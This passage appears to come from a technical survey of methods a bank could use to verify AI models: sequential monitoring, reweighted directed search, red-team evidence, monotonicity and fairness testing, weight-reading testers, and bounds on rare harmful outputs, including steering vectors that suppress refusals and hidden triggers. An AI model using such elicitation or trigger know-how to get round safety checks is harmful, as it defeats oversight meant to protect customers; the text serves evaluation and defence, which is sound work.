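Bharti and colleagues simulated 250 streams, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. When about 1% of the streams were faulty, the Bonferroni and average methods were fastest, and the product method raised no alarm within 1,000 steps. When 30% were faulty, all four methods took similar times. When 75% were faulty, the product and balanced methods needed at most about 50 steps and were faster than the other two. The researchers then tested a medical image classifier on ten types of image, and its average error was at least 0.05 on eight of them. The product and balanced methods detected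 the problem first. After the researchers corrected the predictions for every type except colon endoscopy, the Bonferroni and average methods were fastest, with the balanced method close behind.

The balanced method is a good default for a bank that can't predict whether a fault will be local or widespread, provided the streams are independent. Ramdas and Wang show that averaging e-values is always valid, whereas multiplying simultaneous e-values relies on independence. If the bank scores the same conversations against 100 rules, one bad reply can break several rules, so the bank should use the average.

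### What directed search gains and loses

If violations could be anywhere, no search strategy is guaranteed to beat random sampling, but real failures cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors made by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Single values accounted for 86% and 81% of errors in two other combinations of model and problem. By concentrating on such inputs, the researchers estimated failure rates with up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling needed. But they left out combinations with too few failures to measure, and they knew in advance which parts of each problem could vary, whereas someone testing a bank assistant has to guess which features of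 a conversation matter.

Directed search also changes what the results measure. Suppose 1% of the conversations in a test distribution involve executors, and the assistant discloses data in 10% of those and in no others. The violation rate is then 0.1%. If the bank draws half of its sample from the original distribution and half from executor conversations only, 50.5% of the sample will involve executors, and about 5% will contain a disclosure. Reporting that 5% as the violation rate would overstate it by a factor of about 50.

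The bank can correct this by weighting each result by its conversation's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the sampling plan. An executor's conversation gets a weight of 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02, and any other gets 0.99/0.495, or 2. The weighted rate is 0.1% on average. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which applies this method to experiments on the inner workings of models, recommends always including some draws from the original distribution to limit the weights. If half the draws come from that distribution, no weight can exceed 2.

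*CELEUS* (2026) combines such weights with e-processes, so an evaluator can choose informative cases and stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. It also uses a smaller model to predict the results of cases not yet scored. On three language benchmarks, it needed 54% to 62% fewer labelled cases than uniform sampling with a standard e-process. Without the weights, its estimates were off by one to two percentage points, which might not matter much on a benchmark but is at least ten times the bank's tolerance. In a simulated test, Cer-Eval, an earlier adaptive method, produced 95% intervals that missed the true value 16.1% of the time, because it used the same results to group the cases and to calculate the interval.

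Weighting works only if the tester knows the probability of choosing each case. Nobody can calculate that probability when an expert picks cases on a hunch, so the expert's results can prove that violations exist but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

### What a failed attack is worth

Companies often hire experts to attack a model before release, which is called red-teaming. Kaur counts a whole campaign of messages that build on one another as one trial, because the messages are neither independent nor drawn from the same distribution. A second trial starts again with a different expert, or a different random seed for an automated attacker, and carries nothing over from the first.

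One trial can still provide a lot of evidence. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against a bad model and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. Kaur measures the evidence from one failed campaign, in bits, as

κ = |log₂((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))|,

where each bit halves the odds that the model is bad. If campaigns succeed against 90% of bad models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure is worth 3.17 bits and divides the odds by nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence that a model's violation rate is 0.5 in 1,000 and not 1 in 1,000. But if campaigns also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, five failures together are worth only 2.92 bits. If they succeed equally often against both, a failure is worth nothing. The success rate against bad models, which is what attackers usually advertise, is 90% in all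 three cases.

To estimate q₁, the bank needs a positive control, which is a model it already knows is bad, such as an old version of the assistant that leaked data. It also needs an acceptable model to estimate q₀. Kaur finds that laboratories often build models suitable as positive controls but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on these models.

A handful of control campaigns is not enough to establish how much a failed campaign should lower the odds. Suppose the bank runs ten against each model, and nine succeed against the bad model but only one succeeds against the acceptable model. The best estimate is still that a failed campaign divides the odds by nine, but the 95% lower bound on q₁ is only 61%, and the 95% upper bound on q₀ is 39%. At those bounds, a failed campaign would divide the odds by just 1.5.

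## Rules that relate several inputs

Suppose the bank also uses a model to score loan applications, with the rule that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score. This is a relational rule, so a checker has to compare scores to find a violation. With a pointwise rule, no way of choosing queries is guaranteed to beat random sampling. With the income rule, the choice matters a lot, and a bad one can miss a model that gets half its scores wrong.

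To keep the test simple, the bank could vary only the income in an application, in a million steps from lowest to highest. The resulting list of a million scores complies with the rule if the scores never fall. Its distance from compliance is the smallest share of scores that would have to change to make it comply. Goldreich stresses that property testing goes beyond statistics about how often something occurs. For example, shuffling the list would leave the frequency of every score unchanged but could break the rule almost everywhere.

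### Where random comparisons fail

Suppose a million scores should be in ascending order but run 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on. Half the scores would have to change for the list to comply, one in each swapped pair. But only the 500,000 swapped pairs violate the rule, out of about 500 billion possible pairs, so checking a random pair finds a violation about once in a million tries.

The checker can do better by sampling many scores and comparing each with all the others, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size. About 2,450 scores would then reveal a violation 95% of the time. Rubinfeld notes in *Monotonicity testing* that the sample size needed for such a list grows with the square root of its length.

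Comparing neighbouring incomes would find a violation in this list almost at once, but it fails on other lists. If the scores rise from 1 to 500,000 and then from 1 to 500,000 again, about half of them must change, but only one of the 999,999 neighbouring pairs is out of order. A random pair from the same list would be out of order a quarter of the time. A tester that works on every list has to compare both incomes that are close together and incomes that are far apart.

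### Testing order with binary search

Rubinfeld and Tam (2024), in *Lecture 13*, describe a tester that does this by repeating a short procedure:

1. Pick an income at random and query its score.
2. Search for that score as if the list were in order. Query the score in the middle, continue in the upper half if the target is higher and in the lower half if it is lower, and keep halving.
3. Reject the model if the search does not end at the income picked in step 1.

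Halving a set of a million incomes about 20 times leaves one, so each search takes at most 20 queries. If two scores are equal, the tester treats the one for the higher income as slightly larger.

If seven incomes have the scores 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and 7, a binary search for the third score, 4, starts at the middle score, 3. Since 4 is larger, the search moves right, away from the third income, and fails. Searches for the first and fifth scores also fail. Searches for the other four scores, 1, 3, 5 and 7, succeed, and those scores are in increasing order.

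Scores whose searches succeed are always in order. At the last midpoint that any two of these searches share, the search for the lower income either stops or goes left, and the search for the higher income either stops or goes right, so the lower income must have the smaller score. Changing only the scores whose searches fail would therefore repair the whole list. If the model is ε-far from compliance, more than a share ε of searches must fail, and the checker needs about ln(1/δ)/ε searches to find a failure, as with a pointwise rule. Each search takes about log₂(n) queries, where n is the number of incomes.

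In the table below, the lists are in order except for some swapped neighbours, and both methods detect the fault at least 95% of the time.

| Share of scores that must change | Random sample, all pairs compared | Binary search, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2,450 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 5,500 | 580 |
| 1 in 100 | 17,300 | 5,980 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 54,700 | 59,900 |

Binary search still has an advantage in the last row if the checker stores the answers, because the searches share many of their early midpoints and need only about 22,500 different queries. The advantage also grows as the list gets longer. With a trillion incomes, each search would take 40 queries instead of 20, while the random sample would have to be 1,000 times as large.

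*Adaptive Lower Bound for Testing Monotonicity on the Line* (2018) proves that no tester can do much better, because the task takes on the order of log(εn)/ε queries even if the checker chooses each query in light of earlier answers. A model with fewer possible outputs is easier to test. If it only approves or declines applications, on the order of 1/ε queries are enough. For such a model, Raskhodnikova also shows how to estimate the distance from compliance, as a tolerant tester must. The checker samples on the order of 1/ε² incomes and calculates how many decisions would have to change for the sample to comply.

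The binary-search argument works for any distribution of incomes. If the bank picks the starting incomes from real applications, the test puts an upper limit on the share of real applicants whose scores would have to change, instead of on the share of possible incomes.

### Several features at once

Real applications have many features, and a rule may cover several of them. Suppose a model takes 20 yes-or-no features as input, such as whether the applicant has a steady job, so there are 1,048,576 possible applications. The rule is that gaining a favourable feature never turns an approval into a rejection. The checker can pick an application at random, pick one of its features, and query the model with that feature set to no and then to yes.

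Rubinfeld and Tam prove that if the model is ε-far from compliance, at least a fraction ε/n of these comparisons reveal a violation, where n is now the number of features. At ε = 0.01, about 6,000 comparisons, or 12,000 queries, are enough for 95% confidence.

The proof repairs the model one feature at a time. Wherever gaining the feature turns an approval into a rejection, it swaps the two decisions. These swaps never increase the total number of violations for another feature, which can be shown by checking the possible cases for four applications that differ in two features. Each original violation therefore requires at most two changed decisions, so a model with few violations must be close to compliance.

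For yes-or-no features, the number of queries the best known tester needs grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, instead of with the number itself. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) $n^{1/2}$ queries* that no tester can do substantially better, which nearly closes a gap that researchers had worked on for more than two decades. For d features that each have n ordered levels, testing takes on the order of d × log(n)/ε queries, and *An optimal lower bound for monotonicity testing over hypergrids* (2013) proves a nearly matching lower bound. Ten features with 1,000 levels each give 10³⁰ possible applications, but d × log₂(n) is only about 100.

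*Research Report* (2024) describes a monotonicity tester that security researchers have tried on a model that detects malicious PDF files. Here, monotonicity could mean that adding content to a malicious file never makes the model classify it as safe. The tester works much like a fuzzer, a program that makes random changes to a file and checks for failures.

### A test whose cost does not grow

Some relational rules take no more queries on a huge domain than on a small one. The bank might require that the interest on two deposits add up to the interest on a single deposit of the same total:

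f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y).

A function f is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every x and y. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's linearity test picks x and y at random, queries f on x, y and x + y, and rejects if the equation fails. The standard guarantee is for functions that take a string of bits and return one bit, with addition that ignores carries, so that 1 + 1 = 0. A linear function of this kind returns 1 when a fixed set of positions in the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise.

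Raskhodnikova's proof compares f with every linear function g. Let a(g) be 1 minus twice the share of inputs on which f and g differ, so that a(g) is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time. The squares of these numbers add up to 1, and the probability that f passes one round of the test is

1/2 + 1/2 × Σ a(g)³.

If f is ε-far from linear, every a(g) is at most 1 − 2ε. The sum of their cubes is then at most 1 − 2ε times the sum of their squares. The squares sum to 1, so the probability of passing a round is at most 1 − ε. At a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, the checker needs 2,995 rounds, or 8,985 queries, for 95% confidence, whether the inputs have 20 bits or 20,000.

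The income rule is harder to test than linearity because a wrong score can conflict with very few others. In the swapped list, it conflicts with only one. In the linearity test, every input appears in an enormous number of equations spread evenly over the domain, so wrong values are easier to detect.

### Auditing fairness through Fourier coefficients

The numbers a(g) are the function's Fourier coefficients, which can also describe properties other than linearity. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) uses such coefficients to measure fairness and robustness without rebuilding the model or knowing its type.

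Group fairness compares approval rates between groups, while individual fairness checks whether similar applicants get the same decision. Suppose a model approves young applicants with high incomes and old applicants with low incomes, and rejects everyone else. If all four combinations of age and income are equally common, both age groups have an approval rate of 50%, so the model satisfies group fairness. But it violates individual fairness, because changing only an applicant's age always reverses the decision.

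The Fourier coefficients separate these two cases. When every combination of yes-or-no features is equally likely, the size of the coefficient for age alone equals the gap in approval rates. The probability that changing the age reverses the decision is the sum of the squared coefficients for all sets of features that include age. In the example, the gap is 0 and the probability is 1.

With 20 features there are more than a million coefficients, so the auditor looks only for the large ones. It uses the Goldreich-Levin algorithm, which divides the sets of features into groups, estimates the sum of the squared coefficients in each group from queries, and keeps splitting only the groups whose sum is large enough.

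Ajarra and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, their auditor needs on the order of 1/ε² queries to estimate group fairness to within ε, and on the order of 1/ε for individual fairness and robustness. They also prove a lower bound for group fairness that grows as 1/ε². The number of queries grows at the same rate if an auditor simply samples applicants from both groups. If approval rates are near 50%, estimating the gap between the groups' rates to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 19,200 applicants from each group.

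In the paper's experiments, the auditor's estimates had lower errors than those of existing methods. But the auditor requires each feature to have a fixed set of categories, so it would be easier to use on the bank's scoring model than on an assistant that reads free text.

### Widening predictions until they fit the rule

A bank that finds a violation may not be able to retrain the model. In *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control*, Overman, Vallon and Bayati (2024) widen each prediction into an interval, from f(x) − λ⁻ to f(x) + λ⁺, without changing the model. These intervals form a band, which satisfies the income rule if some curve that never falls stays inside it at every input. The band is ε-far from satisfying the rule if every such curve would leave it on more than a share ε of inputs.

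To choose the widths, they run a property tester on n calibration cases, which are data the model did not train on. Each case has a loss of 1 if the tester rejects and 0 if it accepts. They look for the smallest widths at which

n/(n + 1) × (share of cases rejected) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is a limit the user picks. Conformal risk control, the method they borrow for this step, guarantees that the tester will then reject a new case with probability at most α, averaged over random choices of calibration data. Now suppose the tester rejects any ε-far band with probability at least ρ(ε). If ε-far bands came up too often, rejections would exceed α, so the probability of ending up with one is at most α/ρ(ε).

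In one experiment, Overman and colleagues used 9,568 records from a power plant, where predicted output should fall as a measurement called exhaust vacuum rises. The tester rejected the original model in 75% of cases. With α = 0.05, intervals extending 1.61 below and 1.09 above each prediction reduced this to 5%. They also converted the intervals back into single predictions, whose mean squared error was 11.4, compared with 10.2 for the original model and 16.2 for a model trained to satisfy the rule.

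The guarantee depends on ρ(ε), and the paper's value for monotonicity is wrong. The tester compares two random values of one feature, and the paper says that it catches an ε-far model with probability at least ε². For the swapped list, ε² is about 25%, but the true probability is one in a million. The proof wrongly assumes that two predictions that both miss a particular monotone curve must also conflict with each other. With this method, the bank could therefore get zero-width intervals around a model that needs half its scores changed to become monotone.

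A round of binary search would reject such a list with probability 1/2, but the proof covers only single scores and would have to be extended to intervals. The experiments still show that widening the predictions reduces the number of conflicts between random pairs.

The paper applies the same method to concavity, the property that each extra unit of a feature adds less than the one before. As printed, the test rejects a model when the middle of three predictions lies above the line joining the outer two. A concave curve should lie above that line, so the test checks for convexity, the opposite property.

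### Reading weights instead of outputs

A checker with access to a model's weights can test the model without running it on sampled inputs. Czumaj and Sohler develop such tests for the networks in their hardness proof, which have one hidden layer, take lists of 0s and 1s as input, and output 1 for a violation.

Under their definition of distance, a network is (ε, γ)-close to compliance if changing at most a share ε of the weights in each layer could produce a network that outputs 1, a violation, on at most a share γ of inputs. Otherwise it is (ε, γ)-far.

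The tester picks some input nodes and hidden nodes at random and reads only the weights that connect them to each other and to the output. This gives a miniature network. The tester scales up its output, subtracts a safety margin, and rejects if any input to the miniature still gives a positive result.

If the full network is far from compliance, some input must produce a large positive value at its output node, and a random miniature will probably preserve enough of that value to exceed the margin. If the full network always outputs 0, sampling error is unlikely to push the miniature's output value above the margin on any input. The number of weights read is on the order of ln²(1/(εδ))/ε⁶, regardless of the network's size.

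This number can still be enormous. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the sample sizes in the proof multiply to about 3 × 10²² weights, so reading every weight in any network that exists today would be easier. The theorem is more useful as evidence that a small part of a network can show how the whole behaves.

Reading a network's weights can sometimes reveal a fault that random inputs almost never would. Czumaj and Sohler construct a network with two important groups of input nodes, the second twice as large as the first. It outputs 1 only if the number of 1s in the first group is more than twice the number in the second. A random input usually has about twice as many 1s in the second group as in the first, so the network outputs 0. With groups of 1,000 and 2,000 nodes, the chance of an output of 1 is below 10⁻⁵⁴. The weight-reading tester can reject networks of this kind because removing the fault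 would require changing many weights.

This network is almost perfectly compliant by the usual measure, and a bank could safely use it if customers entered random bits. But an attacker could trigger the fault by filling the first group with 1s and the second with 0s.

This tester has two-sided error. The number of weights a one-sided tester must read grows at least in proportion to the number of hidden nodes, because a checker who has read fewer can't rule out that the unread weights cancel any violation.

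The two-part distance can also make a test too easy to pass. Czumaj and Sohler prove that unless ε or γ is very small, every network of this type is close either to one that always outputs 0 or to one that outputs 1 for every input except all 0s. In both of those networks, changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never lowers the output. A tester for a rule like the bank's income rule could therefore accept every network without reading any weights. With 10,000 input nodes and γ = 1%, this happens once ε reaches about 5%.

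### When the input distribution is unknown

These results treat every list of 0s and 1s as equally likely, but real inputs follow a distribution that may be unknown to the checker. A distribution-free tester must work for any distribution and can learn about it only from samples. In Czumaj and Sohler's version, the tester may read individual bits of sampled inputs and individual weights. They prove that, for any constant k, it must read at least on the order of n^(1 − 1/k) of these bits and weights, where n is the number of input nodes. For large k, this is almost proportional to n.

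For k = 2, the proof compares two random networks. The first almost certainly outputs 0 on every input. The second looks similar, but its input nodes come in pairs, and the two nodes in each pair have matching weights to some of the hidden nodes. Each real input switches on exactly one pair, and the matching weights reinforce each other and produce violations.

A checker can't tell the networks apart until it reads weights from both members of a pair. With random pairs, this takes on the order of √n reads, for the same reason that two people are likely to share a birthday in a group of far fewer than 365. The sampled inputs hardly help, because each contains only two 1s, so a checker that reads a few bits of an input will probably see only 0s.

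Running the second network on one complete input would expose the fault. Ordinary output sampling therefore works for any distribution the checker can draw from, as the pointwise query counts assume, but each query uses the whole input and potentially every weight. This is hardly a drawback for a bank that can run its model with little compute.

### How far these networks are from language models

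Czumaj and Sohler extend their tester to several hidden layers, but the number of weights it reads rises steeply with each added layer. With ℓ hidden layers and one output, it grows as 1/ε^(8ℓ), apart from logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.1, this factor is 10¹⁶ for two layers and 10⁸⁰ for ten. The theorem also requires very wide layers. With two hidden layers and ε = 0.1, each would need more than ten billion nodes.

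Large language models have dozens of layers, each usually thousands of nodes wide. Unlike these networks, they also use attention, which lets each token draw on information from others. Most of their possible inputs are gibberish, so a guarantee that counts all inputs equally would mean little for a bank's customers. The rule "always output 0" is also far simpler than a rule about disclosing account data, which needs a separate judgement of what the output means.

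A tester for this rule could still have uses beyond looking for violations. Czumaj and Sohler point out that two networks f and g agree on every input exactly when the combined network ReLU(f − g) + ReLU(g − f) always outputs 0. A developer who compresses a model might want to check a relation like this between the old and new versions.

### Help from an untrusted developer

The developer of a model knows more about it than the checker does, and could supply evidence that makes checking easier. A proof of proximity lets the checker use such evidence without trusting the developer. If the object being checked has the property, some proof will make the checker accept with high probability, but if the object is far from having the property, the checker will probably reject any proof. *Some properties are not even partially testable* (2013) gives this definition for a Merlin–Arthur proof of proximity,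 in which the checker reads the whole proof and queries a small part of the object.

For the income rule, the proof could be a list of thresholds. If scores run from 300 to 850, the developer states the lowest income at which the score reaches 301, then 302, and so on up to 850. At 20 bits each, these 550 thresholds take up about 1.4 kilobytes. The checker confirms that the thresholds never decrease, then queries random incomes and compares the model's scores with those the thresholds imply.

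The developer's thresholds describe a list of answers that obeys the rule. If the model is ε-far from compliance, it differs from every such list on more than a share ε of incomes, so the developer can't hide the fault by submitting false thresholds. The thresholds turn a relational rule into a pointwise one, because the bank can check each answer against the list separately. At a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, this takes only 2,995 queries, compared with about 22,500 for binary search with stored answers. The developer must submit the thresholds before learning which incomes the bank will test, and the model must stay the same throughout.

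In some cases, a proof reduces the number of queries much more. *Quantum Proofs of Proximity* (2021) considers a string of symbols stored in an error-correcting code, which spreads each symbol's information across many positions. The property to check is that at least one original symbol is neither 0 nor 1. A proof of about log(n) bits, where n is the length of the encoded string, can identify the position of such a symbol. The checker tests whether the encoding is valid and decodes that symbol, using a constant number of queries. Without the proof, even a quantum computer would need on the order of n^0.49 queries.

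*A Structural Theorem for Local Algorithms with Applications to Coding, Testing, and Verification* (2020) describes a property for which a similarly short proof reduces the number of queries needed from almost n to a constant. It also proves a limit on how many queries such proofs can save. *Some properties are not even partially testable* constructs a property for which even a checker that reads only a few bits of the proof would need a proof about as long as the object itself.

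The developer and checker can also exchange messages in an interactive proof. *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* (2023) presents interactive proofs for every property that a broad class of circuits can decide, and the resources they require depend on the circuit. Talwar notes that Herman and Rothblum designed interactive proofs about distributions, which in many cases greatly reduce the number of samples the checker needs. A developer might use one to support a claim about the mix of conversations an assistant receives. Researchers are now studying what a checker with a quantum computer could add, as in *Quantum Interactive Proofs of Proximity* (2026).

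To build such a proof for the bank's assistant, the developer would first have to define precisely what is being checked. If it is a table of the assistant's replies to every possible message, a general-purpose proof would usually require the developer to compute the whole table, which is easy for a million credit scores but impossible for 10⁴⁷⁰ messages. Theorists often avoid this problem by assuming that the prover has unlimited computing power.

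If the object is the list of weights, the developer has a finite file to work with. But proving that the weights are close to those of a compliant model would not be enough, because changing a few weights can alter a model's behaviour on many inputs. The proof would also have to limit the share of conversations affected, as Czumaj and Sohler's second parameter does.

The developer would also have to express the rule as a computation that the proof can cover. For disclosures, that computation might include a language model acting as judge, and any mistakes the judge makes would carry over into the proof. The bank would need some way to confirm that the weights used in the proof are those of the assistant that answers its customers.

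## Violations too rare to find by random sampling

If the bank's assistant disclosed account data once in a billion conversations, a disclosure would happen about once every eight years. To show by sampling that the rate is no higher than that, the bank would need about 3 billion conversations without a disclosure, a figure Ray and Thakkar (2026) calculate from the rule of three in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* The bank would need 25 years to collect that many conversations, and judging them by machine at 5 cents each would cost $150 million.

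Several methods can find rarer violations with less testing. They all use information that a pass-or-fail result leaves out, such as the model's probabilities or the code around the model. Some give a proven bound, while others give an estimate with unknown error.

### Adding up the probabilities of replies

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a checker with access to these probabilities can calculate how likely a disclosure is without waiting for one to happen.

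*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's reply to a given prompt breaks a rule. At the start, all the probability is unresolved. At each step, the checker takes the most likely unfinished reply, runs the model once, and divides that reply's probability among its possible next tokens. When a reply is complete, the rule check scores it. Suppose the compliant replies found so far have a total probability of 70%, the violations total 5%, and 25% is still unresolved. The violation probability for this prompt is then certain to be between 5% and 30%, with no confidence level attached.

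The checker can stop at any time and still have valid bounds. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that always extending the most likely unfinished reply resolves everything above a chosen cut-off probability in as few runs as any method that extends one unfinished reply per run. A reply never becomes more likely as it gets longer, so this checker resolves everything above the cut-off before it extends any reply below it.

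They tested five open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters on leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text, using 300 prompts for each task. They called a prompt risky if the violation probability was above 10%, and safe otherwise. For comparison, they ran a sampler that added up the probabilities of the distinct replies it drew. On toxicity, their method certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the sampler did, with less than a quarter of the computation. On insecure code, their method left 46% of cases undecided.

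These bounds are too wide to rule out rare violations. For the model with the most prompts certified safe on toxicity, the average bounds on the violation probability were 9% and 32%. The replies were also at most 16 or 32 tokens long, and the number of possible replies grows steeply with length. A conversation with the bank's assistant could easily be hundreds of tokens long.

For models that write out their reasoning before answering, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the long reasoning and bounded only the short answer that followed. Among cases where the code drafted in the reasoning was secure, the final answer was certified risky in 22% for one model and 49% for another. A checker who read only the reasoning would have missed these violations.

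### From single prompts to a distribution

To make a claim about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues draw prompts at random, bound each one, and calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share that are risky. Their prompts paired ordinary requests with adversarial instructions. With 95% confidence, for each model, at least 42% of the prompts in the email task were risky. The paper's introduction gives 42% for all three tasks, but the lowest figures in its results are 27% for insecure code and 14% for toxicity.

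The same method is much weaker when the bank wants to clear a model. Suppose the bank samples 149 prompts from unverified callers and certifies every one as safe at the 10% threshold. It can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of such prompts would fail to get a certificate. But the violation rate could still be nearly 12%, because the remaining 98% of prompts could each have a violation probability of 10%. If the bank instead ran the assistant once on each of the 149 prompts and saw no disclosures, it could claim a rate below 2% with the same confidence.

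Token probabilities remove the uncertainty about replies to each prompt, but the bank still has to sample prompts. Even if it could prove that the assistant would never disclose anything in reply to any of the 149 prompts, up to 2% of other prompts might still cause disclosures.

### Why a lower bound cannot clear a model

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* also explores the tree of possible replies, but looks specifically for harmful ones. The researchers first record a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with harm. The search then extends likely partial replies whose activations point in that direction. As soon as a partial reply breaks the rule, the search adds its probability to a running total, because nothing the model writes afterwards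 can undo the violation.

The total is a valid lower bound on the probability of harm even if the direction is useless, because a bad direction only makes the search find less. In one test, the researchers asked Phi-4, a Microsoft model, for the ingredients of an explosive. After computing 1,000 tokens, the search gave a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ at a temperature of 1, and 3.6 × 10⁻³⁴ at a temperature of 0.4. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful replies and gave an upper bound of 26%, so the true probability could be almost anything up to that.

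A lower bound can show that a model exceeds the tolerance but never that it complies, because the replies that the search did not reach could contain any amount of harm. Wadhwa and colleagues' own version of this search certified fewer prompts as risky than their two-sided method did, and it certified none as safe.

A bound of 10⁻³⁴ proves that the model is not perfectly compliant, but it gives the bank no practical reason to reject the model. The definition of harm also matters a great deal at such low probabilities. In a test about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, the rule check flagged any reply that named one of three tools, including Scapy, a general-purpose networking package. Some of the flagged replies also warned that hacking is illegal.

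### Proving part of the input space

Ray and Thakkar reduce the number of runs by proving that a program works on most inputs and sampling only the rest. One of their examples is a safety monitor that always gives the right answer for inputs below 50 but may fail at 50 or above. Only 0.57% of inputs are that large. An automated solver can prove in one step that the monitor is right for all inputs below 50, so the failure rate is known to be at most 0.57% before any sampling.

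If a share w of inputs is left after the proof, and the program fails on a share f of those, the overall failure rate is w × f. To show that this is at most ε, the checker only has to show that f is at most ε/w. By the rule of three, this takes

n ≥ 3w / ε

clean runs, all on inputs from the unproved part. For a limit of 1 in a billion, leaving 1 input in 1,000 unproved reduces the count from 3 billion to 3 million. Leaving 1 in a million reduces it to 3,000. The safety monitor would need about 17 million.

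The bank's check of 149 conversations with unverified callers already works this way, with w = 0.05. A conventional program in front of the account database could make w much smaller. Suppose engineers prove that the assistant cannot disclose anything except in conversations that include a password reset, which make up 1 in 10,000 of all conversations. Then 300,000 password-reset conversations without a violation would be enough to show that the overall violation rate is below 1 in a billion. Machine judging would cost $15,000 instead of $150 million.

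Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, chooses between proof and sampling as it runs. It divides the inputs along the program's branches, estimates how much each possible action would narrow the final confidence interval, and takes the action that narrows it most for the computation it requires. Like the bank's e-processes, DiSE's intervals stay valid whenever it stops.

In one experiment, the tool had to determine whether a failure rate of 0.67% was above or below a limit. It needed about 520 samples however close the limit was, because it could prove most of the answer. When the limit was within 0.05 percentage points of the failure rate, plain sampling had still not settled the question after 200,000 samples. In a test on 126 small C programs, the tool proved the exact rate for 59, compared with 51 for a version that relied on proof alone. But plain sampling gave a narrower interval for 62 of the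 126, mostly because their true rates were close to zero.

The 1-in-a-billion figures come from a calculation, not an experiment. The tool handles only deterministic programs with integer inputs, so it could examine the bank's login code but not the assistant. Another 475 programs from the same collection were unsuitable or took too long. The result also depends on the checker knowing the input distribution. If password resets became ten times as common, the bank's upper bound would be ten times as high.

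### Estimating rare outputs from inside the model

When no proof about the model is available, the remaining methods give estimates. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the general problem low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's outputs have some property, over a precisely defined input distribution, when the property is too rare to appear in a sample.

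The researchers used small transformers with one, two or four layers, and asked how often a particular token would be the model's first choice after random text. To find the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight distributions. They then chose tokens with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and limited each estimation method to the equivalent of 65,536 runs.

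One group of methods used importance sampling, which oversamples inputs likely to trigger the event and reweights the results, as the bank would with its executor conversations. Wu and Hilton looked for such inputs using gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output.

Their other approach works without finding a triggering input. It records the activations just before the output and splits each set into two parts that are uncorrelated across inputs. Combining every first part with every second part can turn 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many of these would produce the target token. The result is correct only if the two parts are independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

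Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests, but Wu and Hilton describe a case where it must fail. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash, which is a scrambled version of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but we can estimate that hash's probability by treating the output as random. A hidden trigger in the bank's assistant might be just as hard to find by search.

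In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to full replies from larger models. They estimate how often a model would give a harmful reply to a fixed prompt. To get more harmful replies, they sample from a copy of the model with a "steering vector" added to its activations, which makes it less likely to refuse. If the steered copy gives a certain harmful reply 20% of the time and the original would give it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence counts as 0.0005 of a harmful reply.

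Testing one reply per request can miss most of the harmful requests that a model will sometimes comply with. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely reply to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them. After 10,000 random replies to each request, it had complied at least once with 74%. Importance sampling matched the rates from this larger test with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

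Some published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹², but 10,000 replies are too few to check them. The estimate will usually be too low if the steered copy rarely produces some kind of harmful reply that the original produces. The bank would also need the model's weights, which a supplier might not share.

The wording of a request also affects how likely a model is to give a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times, without trying to make a harmful reply more likely. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. An accurate estimate for one prompt can therefore be wrong when a customer words the same question differently.

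### Reaching a rare event in stages

A rare event may be the last of several steps that are each fairly common. If 1 in 10 inputs reaches the first level of some score, 1 in 10 of those reaches the second, and so on, then an event at the ninth level has a probability of 1 in a billion. Staged sampling estimates each of these fractions separately and multiplies them. At each level, it discards the low-scoring samples, copies the others, and randomly changes the copies, accepting only changes that keep them above the current level.

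Parulekar and Liu (2026) do this with activations instead of text in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using the same small models and tokens as Wu and Hilton. Their score is the gap between the target token and the model's first choice. The random changes follow a probability distribution that they fitted to real activations, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how good the fit is. The activations found at the last level may not be ones that an actual input would produce.

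Which method looks best depends on how the comparison treats errors. If p is the true rate and r the estimate, Wu and Hilton's measure of error is

p/r − ln(p/r) − 1.

An estimate that is ten times too low scores 6.7, and one that is ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero gets an infinite score. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a checker would not know in practice. Parulekar and Liu instead use

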